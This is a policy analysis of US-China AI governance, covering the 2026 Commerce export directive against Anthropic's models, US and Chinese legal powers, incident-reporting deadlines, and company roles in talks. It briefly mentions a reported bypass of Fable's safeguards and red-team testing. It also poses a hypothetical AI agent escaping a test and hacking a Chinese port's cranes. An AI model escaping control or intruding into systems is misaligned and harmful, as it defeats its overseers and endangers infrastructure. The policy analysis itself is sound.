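The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive goods, software or technology. The department can do this by publishing a general rule or by sending an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells a named company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a *deemed export*, so export controls can affect who works in an American laboratory.

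Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and, because of its hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was a version of the later Mythos 5 for the general public, with safeguards. Before its launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

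Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reportedly told senior officials about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites press reports for this, and much of the detail remains classified or disputed.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone,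 which it described as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A US official confirmed to reporters that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed but objected. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to everybody, no developer could release a new model.

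On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, eighteen days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned with new guardrails that limited its abilities and sent more requests to weaker models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) notes that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

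The letter's legal basis was weak in several places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two stated grounds for it: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that risk reaching foreign military intelligence services. The rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered a user in Toronto as well as one in Shanghai. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had told industry the opposite about cloud software in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant the power that the letter relied on.

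A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. This was one of the few arguments available to the customer, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies. Withdrawing the letter also let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

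An agreement with China could strengthen the case for an export control, because the 2018 act lists fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations" among its purposes. But the law governs transfers rather than training, so a developer could build a forbidden model without an export licence if only American staff had access to it. The regulations also generally exclude published technology and software, so they give officials little control over an open-weight model after its release.

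The letter influenced companies that had not received one. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening when it previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although no law required it to delay a wider release. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

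### The critics and the government's reasons

Critics on the left and on the libertarian right reached similar conclusions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one company's model while blocking a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election, without disclosing it. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the arrangement worse than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Londoño dislikes that kind of approval too, but says it at least follows a known procedure, ties decisions to specific risks and is overseen by Congress. The companies do not know what makes a model too dangerous to release or how to make it safe enough.

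The government has not published its reasons for the June letter. It reportedly acted on a serious worry that a way past the safeguards might have let anyone use Fable to find previously unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Despite its doubts about the law, Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would benefit. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

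The argument for secrecy was stronger in the cryptography case, because a full public explanation might have shown attackers where to look. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to speed up their move to new encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and bitcoin fell sharply that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and companies trying to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

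That is a good reason to keep the evidence secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the rules secret. A government can classify a test and still publish who decides, how long the decision may take and where a company can appeal. Chinese officials could read these rules when weighing an American promise. They can learn from the June episode that Washington can stop a model within hours. They can also learn that it did so in a private letter to one company, on contested legal grounds, and gave up the power eighteen days later after talks that outsiders could not follow.

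### When the government is the customer

The Pentagon can also put pressure on developers by refusing to buy from them. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, as Amodei (2026) pointed out on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) But the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have such vetoes, and it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government took action against Anthropic.

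Procurement law lets officials quickly exclude a company from military contracts, which can also deter other contractors from dealing with it, but it doesn't let them decide what the company builds or sells elsewhere. Anthropic sued over the government's measures against it, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked them as probable retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute. The Center for American Progress described the dispute as ongoing after the framework was finished in August.

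Anthropic kept its two restrictions and its other customers. The NSA, part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos in early June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that depends on a company's product cannot easily carry out a threat to stop using it. An agreement with China would raise the same difficulty, because American agencies would want to keep access to the models their diplomats had promised to restrict.

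### What Congress could add

Congress has broad power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, so a statute would have a much firmer legal basis than a letter from the Commerce Department. A statute can cover every developer above a threshold, apply to training as well as release, and set penalties. Delay is its major drawback. Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention about eighteen months after the United States ratified the treaty.

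A treaty by itself is often not enough to make companies comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation binding the United States internationally does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Congress has to pass legislation unless the treaty takes effect without it, which is unlikely for detailed duties on companies.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They could hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, which might make the secret framework public. To pass a law, they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Among the bills they could start from, the Remote Access Security Act would fill one gap in export law, and the Center for American Progress points to the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a wider system.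 The center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that officials disclose the action, courts can review it and Congress can override it.

The most useful law for backing an American promise to China would name one federal office to receive incident reports, set a reporting deadline measured in hours, and require companies to keep the records needed to reconstruct what happened. The next most useful step would be a power to suspend a release. Congress could enact both before any treaty exists, and American negotiators could then offer Beijing something they already had the power to deliver.

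### Speech, searches and property

Even Congress must comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required export licences for it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that source code is protected speech.

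Model weights are a harder case. They are billions of numbers that no human reads for meaning, so they look more like a machine than a pamphlet. A researcher publishing them could reply that other researchers study and learn from them. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. A narrow ban on releasing weights with a proven dangerous ability would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing. The NSA's reported idea of requiring clearances for cryptographic research would be riskier still, because it would restrict mathematicians' exchange of ideas and governments have rarely used clearances that way.

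The First Amendment also limits informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not use threats to punish or suppress speech. Officials may therefore ask a company to delay a model, but the request might be unlawful if the company could show that officials had threatened it with an export order because they disliked its public statements.

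The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, though they can get one without evidence of a crime. Courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining. Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation, so Congress would be wise to provide for warrants or make consent to inspection a condition of a licence. Either approach could allow an inspection within a day or two if the law sets up the procedure in advance.

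The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, including trade secrets, for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that pesticide makers had given to regulators, the Supreme Court said the government could owe compensation if it disclosed secrets after promising to keep them confidential. An American agency that passed a developer's test results to China after such a promise could face a large claim. A law that specified beforehand which results the government might share would reduce that risk.

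### Taking over a laboratory

Nationalisation is the extreme case, and the president probably could not order it alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A takeover of an AI developer would need a statute that clearly allowed it.

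A government takeover would also be expensive. Basu reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Compensating shareholders at that price would cost considerably more than the United States spent on defence in 2025, and OpenAI is only one of the leading companies. Owning its shares would not oblige its researchers to stay.

The Cairo Review predicts a slower progression, in which the government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then sets conditions on risky training and releases, and later moves to classified projects and government priority over chips and power. The government already has some precedents. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry in the national interest, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump later revoked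 it. His administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 he showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers. A minority stake would give the government some influence and perhaps a board seat, but not the legal power to order a shutdown.

A crisis could speed all this up, such as a model that made biological weapons much easier to build or a sudden breakthrough by China. The government could also build its own laboratory and run it directly, but private developers would continue their work unless Congress closed them down or restricted their access to chips.

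### The European contrast

The European Union started with a statute, the AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate these models, require a provider to withdraw one from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can read the rules in advance and challenge decisions in court.

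The EU would have trouble matching the speed of the June letter, and its authority does not extend to the most sensitive uses. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Brussels can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot as easily stop a company in California from training one, so a promise about what happens inside a foreign laboratory would be much less credible than one about sales in Europe.

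### Could Washington send an alert within 48 hours?

The June order requires no reports from companies. If the US government promised to alert China within 48 hours of a serious AI incident, federal officials would therefore depend on companies reporting it voluntarily, or on reports that companies must make to other authorities.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The limit falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious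 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm.

This example assumes that a company recognises the incident as soon as it discovers it and then uses all the time the rule allows. The authority that receives the report takes 6 hours to pass it to Washington, and federal officials take another 12 to assess it and send the alert. The 48 hours start when the company discovers the incident.

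| Rule | Company reports after | Beijing hears after | Against the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | 42 hours | 6 hours to spare |
| EU code, infrastructure disrupted | 48 hours | 66 hours | 18 hours late |
| New York | 72 hours | 90 hours | 42 hours late |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 120 hours | 138 hours | 90 hours late |
| California, other incidents | 360 hours | 378 hours | 330 hours late |

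Only California's emergency deadline is short enough, but California law allows state officials to send reports to the federal government without requiring them to. The European authorities have no duty to inform the US government.

Some alarming incidents may fall outside these rules. For example, an American company's AI agent might escape from a test, break into a Chinese port's computers and stop the cranes for a day without hurting anyone. The company might not have to report this, even while officials in Beijing were trying to decide whether the United States had attacked them. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of more than fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The European two-day deadline applies to irreversible disruption, and the cranes would be working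 again by the next morning.

Federal law could improve or worsen the position. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, and the June 2026 order contains no attempt to do so. Congress could override the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on them, but the idea still has supporters. If Congress removed the state deadlines without setting a federal one, the federal government would lose even the 24-hour route.

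A federal duty to report within 24 hours, directly to one national office, would leave officials 24 hours to do 12 hours' work. The law would need to use the same definition of a serious incident as the agreement with China, and to apply as soon as a company has good reason to suspect one. The duty would still not be enough if the agreement's deadline ran from the incident itself. If the port company's intruder went unnoticed in California for 30 hours, and the company then took 24 hours to report and officials took 12 to do their work, Beijing would hear after 66 hours.

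American negotiators could avoid that risk by promising to alert Beijing within 48 hours of the federal government learning of an incident. They could keep that promise under current law, but California law gives companies 15 days to report, so Beijing could wait more than two weeks without anyone breaking a rule. Counting the 48 hours from the company's discovery of the incident is better for both sides, provided Congress passes the reporting duty first.

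Prompt reports from companies would not help if the US government preferred to keep them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government promptly about the weaknesses in encryption, and intelligence officials then worried about China obtaining the research. If an agreement defined "serious incident" broadly enough to cover such a discovery, the United States would know in time but would probably choose not to tell China. Negotiators would do better to write that exception into the agreement than to let China discover that the United States was withholding such incidents.

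## Judging whether the other government can deliver its companies

American officials can demand documents from OpenAI and call its managers to Washington, but they cannot do either with Alibaba or DeepSeek. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American companies. Each government therefore has to judge the other's promise about its companies mostly from public evidence.

### Signs that a promise will hold

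The easiest sign to check is a law already in force that covers the promised conduct. A law on public chatbots, for example, may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A draft law is weaker evidence because officials can still change it. The law should also name a regulator with the power to demand records. If three ministries share the job, each may assume another is handling an incident.

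Past enforcement is better evidence of a government's control over its companies than the text of its laws. Fining an obscure start-up shows little, because the government loses almost nothing by doing it. When a government punishes a company that it depends on or is proud of, it shows that it will accept some harm to its own interests to make its rules stick.

An outsider should also look at how freely companies can move abroad or publish their work. If a developer can post its weights online before any official reviews them, it can break its government's promise within hours.

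These signs help to predict involuntary defection, when a government cannot deliver what it promised. They are much less useful for predicting deliberate cheating.

### China's written rules

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The CAC publishes the names of registered services, and there were 346 by March 2025. A foreign official can read the rule and check whether a particular chatbot is registered. But the rule exempts models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally. The assessments also concentrate on content, especially political content, so a model could pass even if it were dangerously good at hacking.

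China's deadlines for reporting incidents are far shorter than American ones. Since November 2025, an ordinary network operator has had four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. That office has one more hour to report the worst cases to Beijing, so the central government could know within five hours. But the rule seems to be written for incidents on an operator's own systems. A Chinese company whose AI agent had broken into the Port of Los Angeles's computers could plausibly argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

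On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls. The draft list would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Companies could not export models trained on what China classes as "core data", and would face restrictions on models trained on "important data", whatever their size. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating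 malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

China's draft controls would apply when a company transfers a model or installs it on servers overseas. They would not apply when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The American letter to Anthropic in June treated such use as an export. If both governments promised to keep a dangerous hacking model away from criminals, the Chinese draft would help stop criminals from downloading it but not from paying to use it online.

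Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Companies had to register some exports while the list was pending. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, but neither company immediately confirmed it.

### Party branches, small shareholdings and private meetings

Much of Beijing's influence does not depend on such rules. Companies with at least three Communist Party members are expected to have a party branch, and company law requires them to support the branch's activities. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Branches in private companies usually lack that formal role, but they give officials a regular way to pass on their wishes.

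State bodies have also bought small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a fund linked to the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a board seat. Local government funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2025. A city that wants jobs and a successful stock market listing may have different priorities from a security official in Beijing. The Cairo Review identifies government purchasing, access to state computing power and informal guidance as further means of state influence.

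The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes how officials consult companies. The commerce ministry led meetings with firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, both closed and more open ones. Officials also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The account of the meetings comes from three anonymous sources, and an American official trying to confirm that Beijing had told companies to withhold a model would have trouble finding better evidence.

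### Does Beijing simply command its companies?

Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that there is "little question" the Communist Party is in command. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he says the party sets long-term strategy and directs private effort toward it, while accepting that company and state interests do not always overlap. The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering", because officials can compel cooperation but also need elite engineers who could leave and companies that compete for customers. It calls the idea that Beijing could nationalise its laboratories overnight partly true but mostly misleading. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies already use American models.

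Earlier disputes give some support to both views. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the CAC opened an investigation and had app stores remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. The penalty is good evidence that Beijing will enforce its rules even against a national champion, but the listing suggests that such companies don't always do what regulators urge.

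A case involving Alibaba's cloud business is closer to an AI incident. In November 2021, one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on servers around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. New rules that September were meant to get such discoveries to China's industry ministry quickly, but the ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks after that report. It suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months. If Beijing had promised to warn Washington of such flaws within 48 hours, it would have missed the deadline because one of its best-known companies had not told it.

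Companies can also try to leave their government's jurisdiction. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Reuters' sources said the authorities were also investigating other start-ups that had moved abroad. Beijing can evidently still act against a company that has moved abroad, but in this case it did so only after the sale.

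Open-weight releases are weaker evidence of a company's independence from the government than they look. Quartz (2026) reports that Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, so a Chinese company that publishes its weights is doing something the president has praised. Its staff may also have their own reasons. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who argued that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and cut short a remark about communism for fear of the censors.

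A release that officials wanted to stop would be a harder test of Beijing's control over developers. Z.ai attended the commerce ministry's meetings about limiting access, yet the weights of its GLM-5.3 model were public by 22 October. The ministry may have approved of the release, or it may not have acted in time. Until Beijing blocks a prominent model or punishes a developer for publishing one, outsiders cannot tell how reliably China would keep a promise to withhold weights.

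The claim that Beijing commands its companies is about half right. Beijing can stop or punish almost any company once it has noticed a problem and decided to act, but it does not always know what companies are doing, and it sometimes wants the same risky release they do.

### The American promise as Beijing sees it

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) published the fullest Chinese attack on American credibility, *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"). It set two conditions for serious talks. The United States should work with China to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. Washington should also prove that its rules apply to American companies before asking China to restrict releases and disclose risks. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that Washington investigate its own firms, make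 them publish how their systems identify users, and submit them to third-party audits.

The main example in Yuyuan Tantian (2026) was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yuyuan Tantian began the post by recalling that China's industry ministry had accused the tool of sending users' locations and identities to remote servers without consent. Yuyuan Tantian also objected to a default setting that lets the tool decide which actions need the user's permission.

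They complained that American "control" means asking China to accept an order that American companies help define. They wrote that Anthropic had spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and had given $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI risks. They argued that a company with that much influence could always have its competitors declared unsafe.

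No ministry signed the post, so it is not a formal negotiating position. But Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as one that often signals official thinking, which makes the post useful evidence of Beijing's concerns. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that two weeks later the foreign ministry itself answered a call by Anthropic's chief executive for Washington to curb Chinese AI. That reply commits the government in a way the post does not. The September talks went ahead although Washington had not publicly met either condition, so Beijing was evidently willing to set them aside.

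The post was wrong that nobody had stood in Anthropic's way, since the Commerce Department had forced the company to take two models offline for eighteen days in June. But that order concerned foreigners' access and did nothing to protect Chinese users or make Anthropic publish its safety tests. The post's point about unequal rules is stronger. The federal testing scheme is voluntary, and its framework is secret. A Chinese official would find that the laws in force are state statutes that Washington has tried to weaken, and that the NSA and the Commerce Department share the regulator's work.

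American companies are also freer to resist. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes and kept selling them to other customers. Beijing could take this as a sign that Washington might fail to make a developer keep a promise. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts also point to Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA as proof that the company serves the state. Washington has trouble answering both suspicions, because evidence that it controls Anthropic would ease doubts about enforcement but also confirm the suspicion that the company serves the state.

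### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The two governments have tried before to limit what they do to help companies. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

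Hacking did fall at first. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye published a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. Active break-ins had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces. FireEye could count only the break-ins it had detected, and some groups may have become better at hiding. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge.

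The improvement did not last. The US trade representative's office concluded in March 2018 that China was still stealing trade secrets through hacking, and that November a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said publicly that China had gone beyond what the agreement allowed. China denied such accusations. The pledge may have helped for a year or two, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to the pledge and how much to the criminal charges and the military reforms.

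One criminal case shows why "knowingly support" was hard to enforce. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a private security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of satellite positioning equipment. Some of the theft from Trimble came after the pledge. Private researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment. To prove a breach, Washington would have had to show that an official helped the company, knew about the theft and meant it to give a business an advantage. Beijing could have denied knowing about the theft or, failing that, said it wanted the positioning technology for its armed forces, since the pledge did not cover military spying.

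A better agreement would have required each government to respond to evidence in a way the other could observe, such as by questioning the company within ten days and reporting the result. Washington would then have known whether Beijing replied, even if it could not know what Boyusec had told Chinese investigators.

### Accusations of distillation

The closest equivalent in AI is *distillation*, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill their models, particularly through false accounts.

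Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that, before the May summit, a White House memorandum alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors, mainly based in China. In June Anthropic wrote to the US Senate about 28.8 million conversations and 25,000 accounts, and a report in September covered some 200 million suspicious exchanges. Yicai's *玉渊谭天：3年13次修改用户隐私协议 Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026), a reprint of another Yuyuan Tantian post, uses these figures to accuse Anthropic of collecting users' data for US intelligence agencies.

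After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and the commerce ministry responded by alleging double standards, according to Tsinghua CISS. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that the ministry has also rejected outright the claim of industrial-scale distillation. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, had not responded by 31 August, according to Bloomberg.

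Neither side's statements do much to establish whether the companies distilled a model. The best evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. A Chinese ministry can know that private companies did not distil a model only if it has examined how they trained their own. Its denial would be more convincing if it published what it had checked. Alibaba could be silent because it is guilty or because its lawyers advised it not to comment.

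Alibaba did act on a different accusation. After a Chinese government database labelled a flaw in Claude as an implanted backdoor, the company banned its staff from using the model. Its staff therefore seem to have been using Claude, although Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies the year before. Each country's rules had failed to stop something engineers found useful.

A promise not to "knowingly support" distillation would repeat the mistake of the 2015 US-China cyber agreement. It would be more useful for the governments to agree on what counts as illicit use, and then on how quickly each must investigate a list of suspect accounts. That would require Anthropic to hand over details that it now shares with American intelligence agencies, which it may not want to do.

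### Whether more control makes a promise more credible

A government with strong control over its companies is unlikely to break an agreement because a company defied it. If Beijing can stop a release with a telephone call, it cannot easily blame a company for a breach, and foreign governments can hold it to a stricter standard. But it could also use that control to order a company to continue in secret. Control also doesn't make a government willing to act. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, but the Chinese military, which answers directly to the Communist Party, did not connect the call.

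Independent companies make it harder for a government to cheat in secret. Anthropic published a statement about the Commerce Department's letter on the day it arrived, and a customer sued the government. An American president who secretly told a developer to break an agreement would risk a similar response, though the risk is smaller when the work is classified and the company wants the contract. Chinese developers and their staff have far fewer safe ways to object in public.

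How much a government's control over its companies reassures the other side depends on whether that side would notice a breach. Anyone can see that a company has published its model weights, so an American negotiator seeking a ban on dangerous releases should want Beijing to have firm control over its developers. But a forbidden training run inside a closed data centre could go unnoticed for months, so Beijing's control would reassure Washington only if outsiders could also check the site.

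## Choosing what part companies play in the talks

Government officials will write any agreement on release tests, data centres or incident alerts, but companies hold much of the knowledge those officials need. A negotiator drafting a reporting deadline, for example, has to know how long engineers usually take to tell a dangerous failure from an ordinary bug. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly given companies a formal part in the AI dialogue announced in September 2026. The governments could do so in several ways, from asking for written comments to giving companies a vote.

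### Advisers outside and inside the delegation

The smallest role for companies is to be consulted before the talks. Kimmel recommends a public call for comments, like the one Washington issued after the May summit about a new US-China Board of Trade. Officials could ask what early signs of danger companies see in the newest open-weight models, and which safety practices both governments could endorse. This takes a few weeks, and officials remain free to ignore the answers. But competitors and foreign governments can read public comments, so a company is unlikely to admit, for example, that it takes nine days to investigate an incident. Officials may then agree to a duty that nobody can carry out, and learn this only when engineers read the signed text.

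American trade law offers a more confidential version. The Trade Act of 1974 requires the president to seek advice from committees of private advisers on trade negotiations, and members with security clearances can read confidential negotiating texts. The AI dialogue began under the trade consultations, so officials already know this system, although a safety agreement would not automatically fall under it. Its weakness is that most of the advisers come from industry. The Washington Post counted 566 advisers in 2014, 480 of them from industry.

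Governments can also bring company engineers into the talks as technical advisers. Negotiators can then get advice within minutes when the other side proposes, say, a new definition of a training run. But the adviser hears both governments' positions and could use them to help an employer. An American adviser from Anthropic would also strengthen the Chinese suspicion that the company serves the state. The adviser has become too influential if officials start repeating technical claims that nobody else in the delegation can check.

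The United States has long put company staff on its delegations to telecommunications conferences. In 1982 Congress allowed them to speak for the country on particular matters and exempted those who do from several conflict-of-interest laws. Before a company's representative can do so, the secretary of state must certify that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified, and the representative must file a financial disclosure. A similar rule for AI would at least force officials to look for a qualified government employee first.

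The 2024 Geneva talks show the risk of mismatched delegations. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is less flattering about the American team, describing the channel as staffed by diplomats and National Security Council generalists, without the institutions that could test frontier models or had authority over them. Either way, adding engineers to one delegation would do little good if the other sent no counterparts.

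### Observers and the 2022 cyber talks

Accredited observers can usually attend some meetings, circulate papers and speak when the chair allows it, but they cannot vote. They make expertise available to every delegation, including those from countries without a frontier developer. But governments then have to bargain in front of people who may talk to the press, so they tend to move difficult discussions elsewhere. Governments also have to agree on which observers to admit.

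The United Nations working group on cybersecurity that began in 2021 argued until April 2022 about what part companies and other outside groups should play. Under the compromise, organisations without formal UN consultative status could apply to attend, but any member state could keep one out by objecting. Before the July 2022 session, Russia objected to 27 organisations and Ukraine objected to five Russian ones. Russia's objections kept out the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva non-profit that helps victims of cyberattacks, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies that includes Microsoft. The chair still held informal meetings with outside groups, but excluded organisations could not take part in the formal session.

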